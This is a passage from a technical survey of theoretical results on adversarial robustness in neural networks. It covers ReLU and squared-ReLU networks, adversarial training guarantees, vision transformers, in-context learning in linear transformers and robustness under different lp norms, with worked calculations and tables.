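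The ratio of this radius to the distance between class centres depends on the data. It is 10% in the example with d = 1,000, and 0.7% for inputs of length √d in 10,000 dimensions with class centres √(2d) apart. But these figures are for random networks, which are right only half the time before any attack, and training changes the weights.

### Training combines the class directions

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) studies networks trained on data whose classes are far apart. The inputs form k Gaussian clusters, each with a single label. The cluster centres have length √d and are nearly perpendicular, so they are about √(2d) apart. The noise level σ is at most 1.

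The networks have one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. Gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, trains both layers. Earlier work showed that once the training loss is low enough, the direction of the weights converges to a stationary point of a margin problem, which is to find the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Frei and colleagues prove that, with high probability over the training data, every such stationary point has two properties.

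- It classifies almost all new inputs correctly, however many neurons the network has.
- An attack of length at most a constant times √(d/k) changes its answer on almost all inputs, provided that each label has a fixed share of the clusters.

They also construct a network for the same data that withstands perturbations of length √d/8, or 9% of the distance between cluster centres. It has one neuron per cluster, with a negative constant term that keeps it off for inputs from other clusters. The √d/8 figure is conservative. When the noise is negligible, a direct calculation gives √d/2, or 35% of the distance.

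The vulnerability is easiest to see in a linear classifier whose weights are the sum of all the cluster centres, each multiplied by its label. Suppose there are 100 clusters. The adversary moves the input by 1% of a centre's length along each of the 100 centres, always towards the wrong label. Each movement lowers the score by 1% of its original value, so together they reduce it to zero. Because the movements are perpendicular, their combined length is only √100 times 1%, or 10% of a centre's length. This is 7% of the distance between centres. For k clusters, the fraction is 1/√(2k).

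A ReLU network could avoid this by responding to only one cluster at a time, as the constructed network does. Gradient flow instead leads to a network which, like the linear classifier, is sensitive to all k directions near every input. Therefore the same attack, up to its sign, works on almost all inputs and on every network that satisfies the stationarity conditions.

The attack direction is also the difference between the two class means. If each label has half of the clusters, these means are 2√(d/k) apart, and the linear classifier fails at half this distance. Its perturbation ratio is therefore 1, the limit for two single Gaussian classes. Averaging over clusters shortens the signal, and the trained network benefits little from the much larger distances between individual clusters.

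The theorem applies mainly in very high dimensions. At σ = 1, its assumptions require more than a million dimensions even for two clusters. With perpendicular centres, d = 10,000 and σ = 0.01, they allow up to 26 clusters. At 26 clusters, the linear classifier fails at a perturbation radius of 14% of the distance between centres. The theorem gives the trained network's radius only up to an unspecified constant.

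Frei and colleagues generalise a result by Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), who assumed that the training inputs are nearly perpendicular. That result concerns attacks on the training inputs and requires fewer inputs than dimensions. It corresponds to clusters without noise, so with n inputs of length √d and a fixed share of each label, the attack length is again at most a constant times √(d/n). The distances are also the same. The inputs are about √(2d) apart, the attack length is of order 1/√n of that distance, and the one-neuron-per-input network withstands attacks of up to 35% of it.

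Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial examples exist in two-layer ReLU networks for low dimensional linear subspaces*, find a different weakness, to perturbations perpendicular to the subspace containing the data. Gradient descent changes the first-layer weights only by adding multiples of training inputs. If all these inputs lie in a subspace, the part of each weight vector perpendicular to it keeps its random initial value, and an adversary can exploit this part as in a random network. Setting this part to zero would make the network immune to perpendicular attacks of any length. Attacks inside the subspace would still limit the robust radius to at most half the distance between centres.

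As a rough estimate, suppose that 5,000 of the d = 10,000 input dimensions contain no data. The first-layer weights start with variance 1/d, and the m output weights are fixed at ±1/√m. The perpendicular part of the gradient then has length about 0.5, so a step of length 4 cancels a score of 2. If the class centres are √(2d) apart, this step is 2.8% of the distance between them. Longer training increases the step needed because the score grows while the perpendicular part of the gradient stays the same.

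### A different activation removes the short attack

Gradient flow can also produce a robust network. According to *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026), Min and Vidal (2025) proved this for clustered data and networks that use a polynomial ReLU, which raises each neuron's output to a power. Their paper, *Gradient flow provably learns robust classifiers for orthonormal GMMs*, assumes perpendicular cluster centres of length 1, which are therefore √2 apart. The certified radius is of constant order, so it is a fixed fraction of that distance.

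A calculation without noise shows why the power matters. Take a network with one neuron per cluster, pointing at the cluster's centre, and an input at one of the centres. The adversary removes a share b of this centre and adds a share aᵢ of each centre with the opposite label. The attack has squared length b² + Σaᵢ², and it succeeds when the opposing neurons match the original one:

- with ordinary ReLU, when Σaᵢ ≥ 1 − b;
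- with squared ReLU, when Σaᵢ² ≥ (1 − b)².

With ordinary ReLU, the adversary can keep Σaᵢ² small by spreading the attack over many centres. Spreading doesn't help with squared ReLU, because the success condition contains the same Σaᵢ² as the attack's length. The squared length is then at least b² + (1 − b)², which is never below 1/2. The radius is therefore about 0.71, half the distance between centres, for any number of clusters.

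The table gives the radius as a percentage of the distance between centres, for negligible noise and an equal number of clusters in each class.

| Clusters | Linear, summed centres | ReLU, no constant terms | ReLU, constant terms of Frei and colleagues | Squared ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 35% | 50% |
| 8 | 25% | 32% | 35% | 50% |
| 32 | 13% | 17% | 35% | 50% |
| 200 | 5% | 7% | 35% | 50% |

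These figures are for networks built by hand, but the power also affects which neurons training favours. Suppose a class has 50 clusters. Summed over the 50 centres, the output of a ReLU neuron of length 1 is about 7 if it points equally at all of them and 1 if it points at a single centre. When the outputs are cubed, the first total falls to 0.14 and the second stays at 1. Ordinary ReLU therefore favours neurons that combine clusters, while higher powers favour neurons that specialise in one.

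### Slow convergence to a robust boundary

Results for gradient flow describe the limit of training. Smorodinsky and colleagues study how long ordinary gradient descent takes to approach a robust limit in about the simplest possible case. The two training points lie at −1 and +1 on a line and have opposite labels. The network has two ReLU neurons, and only their weights and constant terms are trained. The best boundary is at 0, with a margin of 1, half the distance between the points.

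Gradient flow reaches this boundary in the limit once both points are classified correctly. For gradient descent with a small fixed step size, Smorodinsky and colleagues prove that the margin's distance from its optimum shrinks only as 1/ln t after t steps, for almost every starting point with low enough loss. The boundary lies at

(b₂ − b₁)/(w₁ − w₂)

where wᵢ and bᵢ are the weight and constant term of neuron i. The numerator approaches a value that depends on the initial weights, and the denominator grows like ln t. Under a common initialisation the constant terms start at zero, so the boundary starts in the best place and training moves it away.

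In just over 10% of the runs that classified both points correctly, the numerator approached a value of at least 1 in magnitude. If it equals 1 and the step size is 0.05, the denominator is about 11 after a million steps. The boundary is then about 0.09 from the midpoint, and getting within 0.01 would take more than 10⁴⁴ steps.

Smorodinsky and colleagues call this rate prohibitively slow and expect larger networks to do no better, though they haven't proved this. In their example, however, the loss of robustness is small. After a million steps, the network still withstands perturbations up to 45% of the distance between the points, compared with 5% for the linear classifier on 200 clusters.

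## Robustness guarantees for adversarially trained networks

Ordinary training can leave a network vulnerable on data where a robust network exists. For data made of a signal plus noise, there are now proofs that bound an adversarially trained network's robust error on new inputs. These bounds closely resemble the formula for a linear classifier.

### A theorem for two-layer networks

Wang and colleagues study networks with one hidden layer of m neurons. Training changes only the hidden layer, and the output weights stay fixed at ±1/√m. The neurons start in pairs whose outputs cancel, so the network initially outputs zero for every input. No perturbation can change that output, so the first training step uses unperturbed inputs.

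The inputs follow the signal-plus-noise model, with noise of standard deviation at most about 1 in each coordinate. Each observed label is wrong with probability at most β, and the mistakes may be correlated. For a large constant C and a small failure probability δ, the main assumptions are:

- The dimension d is at least Cn‖μ‖² and at least Cn² log(n/δ).
- The signal is strong enough. For ReLU neurons, ‖μ‖² must be at least C√(d/n), up to a logarithm. For smooth activations, ‖μ‖⁴ must be at least Cd.
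- The label noise β is at most 1/C, and the perturbation radius α is at most ‖μ‖.
- The initial weights are tiny, and the step size is at most 1/(Cd²).

After enough steps, the network then gives every training input its observed label under every perturbation of length α. This includes the inputs with wrong labels. On new inputs, the clean error is at most

β + 2 exp(−cλn‖μ‖⁴/(C²d))

where c is another constant and λ measures how sharply the noise density falls away (λ = 1 for Gaussian noise with σ = 1). If the perturbation ratio satisfies r ≤ (1/C)√(n‖μ‖²/d), the robust error is at most

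β + 2 exp(−cλ‖μ‖²((‖μ‖/C)√(n/d) − r)²)

This is a case of benign overfitting, because the test error can still be close to β.

The expression ‖μ‖√(n/d) is familiar. It is the alignment a of the averaging classifier when σ = 1 and estimation noise dominates. With this substitution, the second term of the bound becomes

2 exp(−cλ‖μ‖²(a/C − r)²)

A linear classifier's exact robust error, Φ(−‖μ‖(a − r)), falls at a similar rate, roughly as exp(−‖μ‖²(a − r)²/2). The theorem therefore gives the network about the same guarantee as an averaging classifier whose alignment is C times smaller.

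The first assumption, d ≥ Cn‖μ‖², implies that ‖μ‖√(n/d) is at most 1/√C, so the largest ratio the theorem covers is 1/C^(3/2). This would be about 3% for C = 10, but the published proof for smooth activations needs a C of at least 19,000, which limits the ratio to about four in ten million. Researchers rarely try to keep the constants small in proofs of this kind, so the theorem is more useful for how the error scales than for the radius it certifies. It does not cover ratios near 1, although it allows training at α = ‖μ‖.

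The signal also has to be strong. For smooth activations, the condition is ‖μ‖⁴ ≥ Cd, under which an averaging classifier trained on just one example would have a clean error of at most about Φ(−√C). The condition for ReLU neurons is milder and requires close to the number of examples that any learning rule needs for a low clean error.

Wang and colleagues describe the robust error as near-optimal, which is true only in a loose sense. By their comparison, the excess over β in their upper bound equals the excess in their lower bound raised to a power of order n‖μ‖²/d. Under their assumptions, this power is small. If it were one tenth, for example, an excess of one in a million in the lower bound would correspond to an excess of about one in four in the upper bound.

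### How the proof works

The proof shows that, in this regime, the network's training resembles that of a linear classifier.

1. **The attacks stay near the span of the training data.** Each update adds multiples of attacked training inputs to the weights. Because the initial weights are tiny, the weights lie almost entirely in the subspace that the training inputs span. Leaving this subspace barely changes the score, so the worst perturbation ends within a distance of 1 from it.
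2. **No example dominates the gradient.** Under the logistic loss, an example with attacked score s has weight 1/(1 + e^s) in the gradient. The largest and smallest of these weights stay within a constant factor of each other throughout training.
3. **The average margin grows.** Each step raises the average score of new inputs, on the correct side, by at least a constant times ‖μ‖²G, where G is the average gradient weight times the step size. The length of the network's weights grows by at most a constant times √(d/n)G. Dividing the first by the second gives an average margin of at least a constant times ‖μ‖²√(n/d), or a‖μ‖.
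4. **Scores concentrate around their average.** An attack of length α lowers the margin by at most α. Without an attack, the probability that the margin falls t below its average is at most exp(−cλt²). The attack succeeds only if this fall is at least the average margin minus α, which gives the exponential term in the bound.

The first step also explains why α can be as large as ‖μ‖ in training. The attack stays near the span of the training inputs, where most of the available directions are noise, so it removes only a small part of the signal. An attack perpendicular to the data, like the one Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi found, relies on the initial weights, which are too small here for it to have much effect.

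The second step depends on high dimension. The squared length of an input is about d, but the dot product of two different inputs is only about ‖μ‖² + √d, ignoring logarithms. An update from one example therefore raises that example's score much more than it changes the others. An example with a lower score gets a larger gradient weight, so its score catches up. This prevents the few mislabeled examples from dominating the gradient.

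For smooth activations, the third step is why the condition on the signal is stronger. Wang and colleagues found that an earlier proof by Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett, for ordinary training, did not account at this step for how the slope of the activation depends on the new input. They needed the extra signal to close this gap.

For smooth activations, the proof gives the same robust guarantee for ordinary training as for adversarial training, even after a single step, although the theorem doesn't state this. This follows because the lower bound on the average margin does not contain the training radius and holds from the first training step onwards, and the fourth step of the proof works for any network and any test radius. The theorem therefore shows that adversarial training does no great harm in this regime, but not that it helps. This is consistent with the linear case, where training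 radii below the training margin don't affect the final direction.

### Experiments with 100 examples

Wang and colleagues tested the theorem on Gaussian data with 10% wrong labels. They trained ReLU networks with 1,000 neurons on 100 examples for 1,000 steps and measured robust accuracy with a 20-step search. They varied ‖μ‖ from 1 to 10 and d from 1,000 to 18,000, and kept r at 0.1.

Clean and robust accuracy each changed sharply along a boundary. The reported boundary lay near d proportional to ‖μ‖⁴ for clean accuracy and near d proportional to ‖μ‖² for robust accuracy. The theorem gives these same powers when r is fixed and the signal is strong.

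The second power is doubtful in the range that they tested. Their condition for a low robust error, without logarithms, is that d is well below

n‖μ‖⁴/(1 + α)²

The expression grows as ‖μ‖² only when α is well above 1, but α never exceeds 1 at r = 0.1 and ‖μ‖ ≤ 10. In this range, the expression grows roughly as ‖μ‖³ at the strongest signal and faster at weaker ones, so the two boundaries should have similar shapes. Testing the predicted difference would require larger radii or stronger signals.

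In a second set of runs, the robust training loss went to zero and the robust test error approached the label noise rate of 10%. The settings included ‖μ‖ from 4 to 10 at d = 1,000, and ratios of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.15 at ‖μ‖ = 5. A weaker signal, a higher dimension or a larger ratio gave a higher error. In a further experiment with ratios up to 0.45, networks in higher dimensions could withstand only smaller ratios at the same accuracy.

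A simple linear classifier would also do well on these data. At ‖μ‖ = 5, d = 1,000 and r = 0.1, an averaging classifier trained on 100 examples with 10 wrong labels has an alignment of about 0.78. Its robust error is about 10.03%, nearly all of it from wrong labels in the test data.

The experiments don't satisfy the theorem's assumptions. With 100 examples, n² log(n/δ) is at least 53,000, so even with C = 1, the theorem would require more dimensions than any of these runs had. The learning rate of 0.1 was also far above the theorem's limit. The agreement between the experiments and the theorem suggests that similar behaviour occurs over a wider range than the proof covers.

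Wang and colleagues repeated the tests on handwritten zeros and ones, again with 100 training examples but without wrong labels. They shrank the images to vary the dimension and scaled every image to length ‖μ‖, which they varied from 0.1 to 2 with the ratio fixed at 0.3. They report the same two powers. But scaling an image and its perturbation together only changes the units, so any effect of ‖μ‖ must come from the training procedure, which was not rescaled to match. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for a law about signal and noise.

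### When fitting wrong labels does harm

Other work found that fitting noisy labels damages robustness, and Wang and colleagues cite two examples from 2020. In *How Benign Is Benign Overfitting?*, Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues gave a condition on the data under which perfectly fitting wrong labels harms robust generalisation. In *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter adversarially trained networks on several real datasets and found that the robust test loss began to rise after the learning rate was first reduced, even though the robust training loss kept falling. They examined early stopping as one remedy for this effect, which is now called robust overfitting.

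A classifier that fits a wrong label at a training input misclassifies that point, so it makes a robust error on every new input of the true class within α of it. This adds a lot of robust error if the data are dense enough for many inputs to lie that close together. The effect is negligible in the signal-plus-noise model at d = 18,000 and σ = 1, where two inputs from the same class are typically about 190 apart.

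In high dimension, wrong labels can still do harm by turning the weights away from the signal. We can estimate the size of this effect for the maximum-margin linear classifier by treating the noise vectors as perpendicular, as before. This estimate is a calculation from the model, not a published theorem.

1. An input with a wrong label provides the copy −μ plus noise, instead of μ plus noise. The signal pushes its margin down, so the classifier has to fit more of that input's noise to make up for it.
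2. The maximum-margin weights are a weighted average of these copies. The wrongly labelled inputs therefore get more than their share of the weight, which cancels part of the signal.
3. Compared with the plain average of the same data, the signal in the weighted average is smaller by a factor of

1 + 4β(1 − β) · n‖μ‖²/(dσ²)

The assumption d ≥ Cn‖μ‖² keeps this factor close to 1. For example, at d = 18,000, n = 100, ‖μ‖ = 5 and β = 0.1, the factor is 1.05, and the alignment is 0.29 for the averaging classifier and 0.27 for the maximum-margin classifier. Here the averaging classifier already fits the wrong labels, because each input's own noise contributes more to its score than the signal does. This also helps explain why, as Wang and colleagues remark, their network classifies all the training data correctly after the first step.

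If ‖μ‖ rises to 20 and nothing else changes, the factor is 1.8 and the two classifiers differ much more. The table gives their errors on new, correctly labeled inputs.

| Classifier | Alignment | Clean error | Robust error, r = 0.4 | Robust error, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.77 | below one in a billion | below one in a billion | about one in 20 million |
| Maximum-margin, fits all labels | 0.50 | below one in a billion | 3% | 54% |

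The training margin is about 18, so adversarial training at a radius of 10 (r = 0.5) still leads to the maximum-margin classifier. This classifier robustly fits every training input, including those with wrong labels. The overfitting is benign for clean error, but robust error on new inputs is worse than chance at r = 0.5.

Stopping early would avoid this. One gradient step from zero weights, without an attack, gives the averaging classifier. As training continues towards the maximum-margin direction, the robust training loss falls, but the robust test error rises from almost zero to more than half. A linear model with wrong labels can therefore produce the pattern that Rice and colleagues saw, though their networks may overfit for other reasons.

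Wang and colleagues say that their theorem does not contradict robust overfitting because it assumes a special data distribution and limits the size of the training perturbation. They cite experiments by Dong and colleagues and by Yu and colleagues in which small radii prevented overfitting. They also cite Xing, Song and Cheng, who found that adversarial training with a small radius follows nearly the same path as ordinary training.

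In the linear example, the assumption about the data matters more than the training radius. The damage is the same at every training radius below 18, but it does not show at a small test radius. At r = 0.1, both classifiers in the table have robust errors below one in a billion. The experiments with 100 examples used mostly small ratios, so they are not a strong test of whether fitting the wrong labels was harmless.

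Wang and colleagues also question Chen, Cao and Gu's theorem on benign overfitting in linear classifiers, because its proof does not show that the trained classifier has the small robust training error that overfitting requires.

### Vision transformers

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and combines them through attention. For each patch, it computes a score against every patch in the image, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and averages the patches using these weights. To compute each score, the model takes the dot product of two vectors, one computed from each patch in the pair. Both vectors have length d_h, the attention width.

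*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified model with one attention layer and a fixed output layer. Each input has M patches of d numbers. The first patch is one of two fixed signals, μ₊ or μ₋, depending on the class. The signals are perpendicular and have the same length ‖μ‖. The other patches contain only Gaussian noise, perpendicular to both signals. The adversary can move every patch by up to α. All labels are correct, so the model can overfit only by memorising the noise patches.

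The theorem describes two ranges of α, and a separate result covers larger values.

- **Up to about ‖μ‖/log d_h**, training stays close to training without an attack. The model learns to put its attention on the signal patch.
- **From there up to a constant times ‖μ‖**, the attention weights stay nearly equal, and the model behaves like a linear classifier applied to the average of the patches. It needs more data or a stronger signal, and about M times as many training steps.
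- **At ‖μ‖ and above**, every classifier has a robust error of at least 25%.

In the first range, as the model's value weights, which turn the patches into a class score, align with the signal, the signal patch becomes more useful than the noise patches. The gradient then increases the attention on the signal patch, which helps the value weights align further. In the second range, the perturbations cancel the difference between the updates for signal and noise, so attention stays where it started.

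The logarithm appears because attention weights depend on the exponentials of the scores. During training, the scores grow to about log d_h. If a perturbation changes a patch by a fraction 1/log d_h of its length, a score of that size changes by about a constant, so the weights change by at most a constant factor. A larger perturbation can change the weights by a much larger factor.

Zhang and colleagues express the signal strength as SNR = ‖μ‖/(σ√d), where σ is the noise level. In both ranges, they bound the robust error by

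exp(−C · d · SNR² · (1 − α/‖μ‖)²)

Since d · SNR² equals ‖μ‖²/σ², this is the same as

exp(−C((‖μ‖ − α)/σ)²)

The dimension cancels, and the bound has the same form as the lowest robust error for two Gaussian classes with means μ and −μ. The alignment does not appear in the bound because the theorem requires n · SNR² = n‖μ‖²/(dσ²) to be at least a constant, and with that much data even the averaging classifier has an alignment well above zero. The theorem for two-layer networks requires n · SNR² to be at most 1/C, so the two results cover opposite regimes.

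### Where robustness ends in the patch model

The threshold α = ‖μ‖ is too high. The two signals are perpendicular, so they are √2‖μ‖ apart and their midpoint is ‖μ‖/√2, or about 0.71‖μ‖, from each. At that radius, the adversary can move the first patch to the midpoint for either class. The noise patches contain no information about the class, so no classifier can have a robust error below one half.

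Half the distance between the two signals in this model is ‖μ‖/√2, or about 0.71‖μ‖. This length corresponds to the signal norm in the model with two opposite means, and robustness ends where α reaches it, as it does for Gaussian classes. Zhang and colleagues describe their range of radii, which extends to an unspecified constant times ‖μ‖, as almost tight. Their theorem can be correct only if that constant is below 0.71, because otherwise their error bound could be tiny for some α between 0.71‖μ‖ and ‖μ‖, where robustness is impossible.

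The constant must be smaller still when attention is uniform. The following calculation assumes equal attention on all M patches and ignores the noise.

1. The score is the average of v·x over the patches, where v is a weight vector. Only one patch contains the signal, so the signal contributes at most ‖μ‖‖v‖/(√2M) on the correct side for both classes.
2. The adversary can move every patch by α against v. This lowers the average by α‖v‖, with no division by M.
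3. The model can therefore be robust only if α is below ‖μ‖/(√2M).

If attention stays on the signal patch even under attack, the limit is ‖μ‖/√2, which is M times the limit for a uniform average. The theorem treats M as a constant, so this difference does not appear in its bound. The difference may be the main advantage of attention in this model, since a uniform average over many patches could withstand only a very small perturbation of each patch.

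### Experiments on transformers

Zhang and colleagues tested the two ranges with M = 2, d = 1,024, d_h = 512 and 25 training examples. They trained at three radii.

| Training radius, α/‖μ‖ | Robust training loss | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | falls to zero fastest | concentrates on the signal patch |
| 0.1 | falls to zero | stays nearly uniform |
| 0.5 | does not fall | training fails |

The first two rows fit the theorem. With d_h = 512, ‖μ‖/log d_h is 0.16‖μ‖, and the behaviour changed somewhere between 0.02 and 0.1. The two agree in order of magnitude, which is as much as one can expect when the theorem's constants are unspecified.

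Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure at 0.5 to their result for large radii, but that result applies only from α = ‖μ‖. Robust classifiers exist up to 0.71, so one exists at 0.5. Uniform attention explains the failure better. With two patches, a model with uniform attention can be robust only below 0.35‖μ‖. The radii 0.02 and 0.1 are below this limit, and 0.5 is above it. Memorising noise could not have made the model robust at 0.5, because the noise patches had a length of about 1.6, compared with 12.8 for the perturbation. Training failed at 0.5 because attention never concentrated on the signal patch, which would have made robustness possible.

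A larger experiment varied the number of examples n from 2 to 22 and the SNR from 0.16 to 16, with M = 16 and a perturbation radius of α = 0.05‖μ‖. The boundary between high and low accuracy followed a curve where n · SNR² was roughly constant, as the theorem predicts. At M = 16, the limit for uniform attention is 0.044‖μ‖, just below the radius tested, so the models with high robust accuracy must have learned to give the signal patch more attention.

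These experiments also fall far outside the theorem's assumptions. The theorem requires the attention width d_h to be at least about SNR⁴n²/ε², where ε is the target training loss. At SNR = 16 and n = 25, SNR⁴n² is already 41 million, while the models had an attention width of 512.

Zhang and colleagues ran tests on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, scaling each image to length 5, taking this as the signal norm and adding Gaussian noise. Clean and robust accuracy rose with the number of training images and with the SNR. The same happened with a standard pretrained vision transformer when they trained only its last attention layer. They set the perturbation radius as a fraction of the image's length before adding noise (1% to 10% in most tests), not of the distance between classes. The tests therefore support the benefit of more data and less noise but can't show where the theorem's thresholds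 lie.

Overfitting isn't always benign in models with patches. Wang and colleagues describe a 2023 analysis by Li and Li, which also places a signal patch among noisy ones and shows that a network's ability to memorise the noisy patches leads to robust overfitting. The vision-transformer theorem avoids this outcome by requiring enough data and signal for the model to learn the signal first.

### Learning new tasks from clean examples

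A transformer can also learn a task from labelled examples in its input, called demonstrations, without any change to its weights. This is known as in-context learning. Kumano asks whether a model adversarially trained on many tasks can give robust answers on a new task when all the demonstrations are clean.

The model is a linear transformer, whose attention omits the exponential step. The pretraining tasks are random rotations of the same two Gaussian classes, with noise covariance Σ. The adversary perturbs only the query, the input the model must classify, by a length of at most α.

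For α < ‖μ‖, Kumano proves that one fixed set of weights works for every such task. With N demonstrations, its robust error exceeds the lowest achievable error by an amount of order 1/N, with high probability. The averaging classifier's excess error shrinks at the same rate. Sufficiently deep models that minimise the adversarial pretraining loss also approach the optimum as data grows. For two-layer models, Kumano proves that gradient flow finds such a solution under additional conditions.

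Unlike the bounds for two-layer networks and vision transformers, this guarantee has no unspecified constant in the permitted radius. It covers every α up to the point where robustness becomes impossible. Such a guarantee is easier to obtain in this simplified setting, where the resulting classifier is linear in the query and linear attention has no exponential for a perturbation to disrupt.

The best robust classifier in this setting has the weights

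w = (Σ + sI)⁻¹μ

where I is the identity matrix and s ≥ 0 is chosen so that s‖w‖ = α. At α = 0, this gives Σ⁻¹μ, the best weights for clean error, which rely most on directions with little noise. As α approaches ‖μ‖, s grows without limit and the direction of the weights approaches that of μ. When the noise is equal in every direction, the direction is μ at every radius.

The best clean and robust weights can differ substantially. For example, let μ = (4, 1), with noise variances of 1 and 1/16. The best clean weights are (4, 16), which favor the second coordinate because its noise is low, even though its mean is small. At s = 1, the best robust weights are (2, 0.94), and the corresponding radius is α = 2.21, or 0.54‖μ‖.

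| Weights | Clean error | Robust error at α = 2.21 |
|---|---|---|
| Best for clean error, (4, 16) | about 8 in a billion | 78% |
| Best for robust error, (2, 0.94) | about 5 in a million | 2.2% |

The best clean weights fail because the adversary can easily reverse a coordinate whose signal has length 1, however precise that coordinate is. Kumano proves that a model with ordinary pretraining cannot reach optimal robustness, even with unlimited tasks and demonstrations. More data would only bring it closer to the best clean weights. Adversarial pretraining lowers the robust error but raises the clean error, which stays higher even with unlimited data.

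The number of layers needed depends on the noise. The best weights are a combination of μ, Σμ, Σ²μ and so on, and a deeper model can use more of these terms. The number of terms needed equals the number of distinct noise variances among the directions that contain some of the signal. One layer is enough when all the variances are equal, and the example above needs two. Kumano also finds that, under mild conditions, robust prediction needs more demonstrations than ordinary prediction to get equally close to its optimum.

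## Changing the norm changes what can be proved

Some threat models limit the total change (l1) or the number of coordinates that change (l0), rather than using the l2 ball or the per-coordinate (l-infinity) limit. For two Gaussian classes, one rule gives the lowest robust error under l2, l-infinity and l1 limits. That error depends on the signal's length and on how the signal is spread over the coordinates.

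### The signal left after an attack

Dan and colleagues state the rule for any perturbation set that is closed, symmetric about zero and convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The ball of every lp norm with p ≥ 1 qualifies, where

‖v‖_p = (|v₁|^p + … + |v_d|^p)^(1/p)

The noise may have any covariance matrix Σ, so it can be larger in some directions than in others. To compare a vector v with the noise, define

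N(v) = √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

which is ‖v‖/σ when the noise level is σ in every direction. An adversary who moves the two class means towards each other by a vector z leaves a signal of μ − z. The most damaging z in the perturbation set is the one that minimises N(μ − z). Dan and colleagues call twice this minimum the adversarial signal-to-noise ratio, written S here. The lowest robust error of any classifier is

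Φ(−S/2)

They simplify a result of Bhagoji and colleagues, and the proof is short.

1. Let z be the minimiser. As in the l2 proof, moving every input by −yz shows that no classifier has a robust error below Φ(−N(μ − z)).
2. A linear classifier with weights w has a robust error of Φ(−(w·μ − ε‖w‖*)/√(wᵀΣw)), where ε is the radius and ‖w‖* is the dual norm of w.
3. Choose w = Σ⁻¹(μ − z). Since z is the closest point of the set to μ, no other point of the set has a larger dot product with w, so the attack lowers the score by exactly w·z. The fraction in step 2 then equals N(μ − z), and the classifier achieves the minimum.

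For an l2 ball and equal noise, the closest point is αμ/‖μ‖, and S/2 = (‖μ‖ − α)/σ. The perturbation ratio and the signal-to-noise ratio then determine the lowest robust error.

With unequal noise, those two numbers are not enough to determine the lowest robust error. In the example used for in-context learning, μ = (4, 1), the noise variances are 1 and 1/16, and the lowest robust error at α = 2.21 is 2.2%. A second model with the same signal norm and equal noise of σ = 0.73 in both directions has the same lowest clean error, but its lowest robust error at that radius is 0.43%. The best attack on the first model is z = (2, 0.94), which removes half of the first coordinate's signal and 94% of the second's.

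The rule also shows when robustness becomes impossible. The adversary can remove the whole signal exactly when the perturbation set contains μ, so the threshold for an lp attack is ε = ‖μ‖_p. Below the threshold, the adversary can always shrink μ by the corresponding perturbation ratio, ε/‖μ‖_p, and may be able to do more damage with the same ε.

### How fast a learner reaches the optimum

A learner has to estimate μ and Σ. Dan and colleagues use the sample mean and the sample covariance, compute the most damaging z for these estimates, and set the weights as in step 3. They prove that the excess over the lowest robust error is, with high probability for large n, at most of order

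exp(−S²/8) · S · d/n

They also prove a minimax lower bound. For any learning rule, there is a distribution with the same S for which the excess is at least of order exp(−(1/8 + o(1))S²) · d/n, where the o(1) term vanishes as S grows. The two bounds therefore agree up to lower-order factors in S.

The lower bound comes from ordinary classification. Given any Gaussian problem with signal μ′, Dan and colleagues construct a longer signal μ for which the best attack leaves exactly μ′. A learner that does well on the attacked problem would also do well on the ordinary one. Learning under attack is therefore at least as hard as learning from the weaker signal without an attack, and known lower bounds for ordinary classification carry over.

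For l2 and σ = 1, the attack multiplies the excess error by about

exp(α‖μ‖ − α²/2)

At ‖μ‖ = 5, this factor is about 11 for r = 0.1 and 3,000 for r = 0.4. The lowest achievable error rises by similar factors, 12 and 4,700, so the learner's excess error stays roughly the same fraction of it. A radius of order 1/‖μ‖ increases the error by only a constant factor.

For norms other than l2, the averaging classifier generally falls short of the optimum even with unlimited data. Dan and colleagues simulated an l-infinity attack with ε = 0.1 in 50 dimensions with σ = 1. In one case, the first coordinate of μ was 1.1 and the other 49 were 0.1. The best attack removes the signal in those 49 coordinates and leaves a signal of 1 in the first, so the lowest possible robust error is 15.9%. The averaging classifier still uses all 50 coordinates, and by the formula in step 2 its robust error with unlimited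 data is 19.9%. In the simulation, its excess error levelled off above zero, while the new rule's kept falling.

### Spread-out and concentrated signals

An l-infinity adversary moves every coordinate of μ towards zero by ε, or all the way if the coordinate is smaller than ε. This does far more damage when the signal is spread thinly across many coordinates. The table compares three signals with d = 1,000, ‖μ‖ = 5 and σ = 1. The l2, l-infinity and l1 columns give the radius at which an adversary can remove the whole signal.

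| Coordinates with signal | Size of each | l2 | l-infinity | l1 | Lowest robust error, l-infinity radius 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | about one in 2 million |
| 100 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 | 50 | 0.003% |
| 1,000 | 0.158 | 5 | 0.158 | 158 | 3.3% |

An l2 adversary needs the same radius to remove each of the three signals. An l-infinity adversary removes the evenly spread signal at a radius of 0.158 per coordinate. That radius leaves 4.84 of the concentrated signal's 5 units, and removing all of them takes a radius of 5. An l1 adversary reverses the order. A budget of 5 removes the concentrated signal but leaves 4.84 units of the evenly spread one.

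This also explains a formula in *Understanding and Quantifying Adversarial Examples Existence in Linear Classification*, which claims that for lp attacks, a useful robust linear classifier requires a signal-to-noise ratio ‖μ‖/σ of order d^min(1/p, 1/2). The threshold ‖μ‖_p gives the same result if the budget equals the typical lp length of the noise and the signal has the most favourable shape, which is concentrated for p above 2 and evenly spread for p below 2. As p grows, the exponent 1/p falls to zero. At p = ∞ and d = 1,000, the largest noise coordinate is typically about 3.4σ, so a concentrated signal only has to be longer than 3.4σ, while an evenly spread one has to be longer than 108σ.

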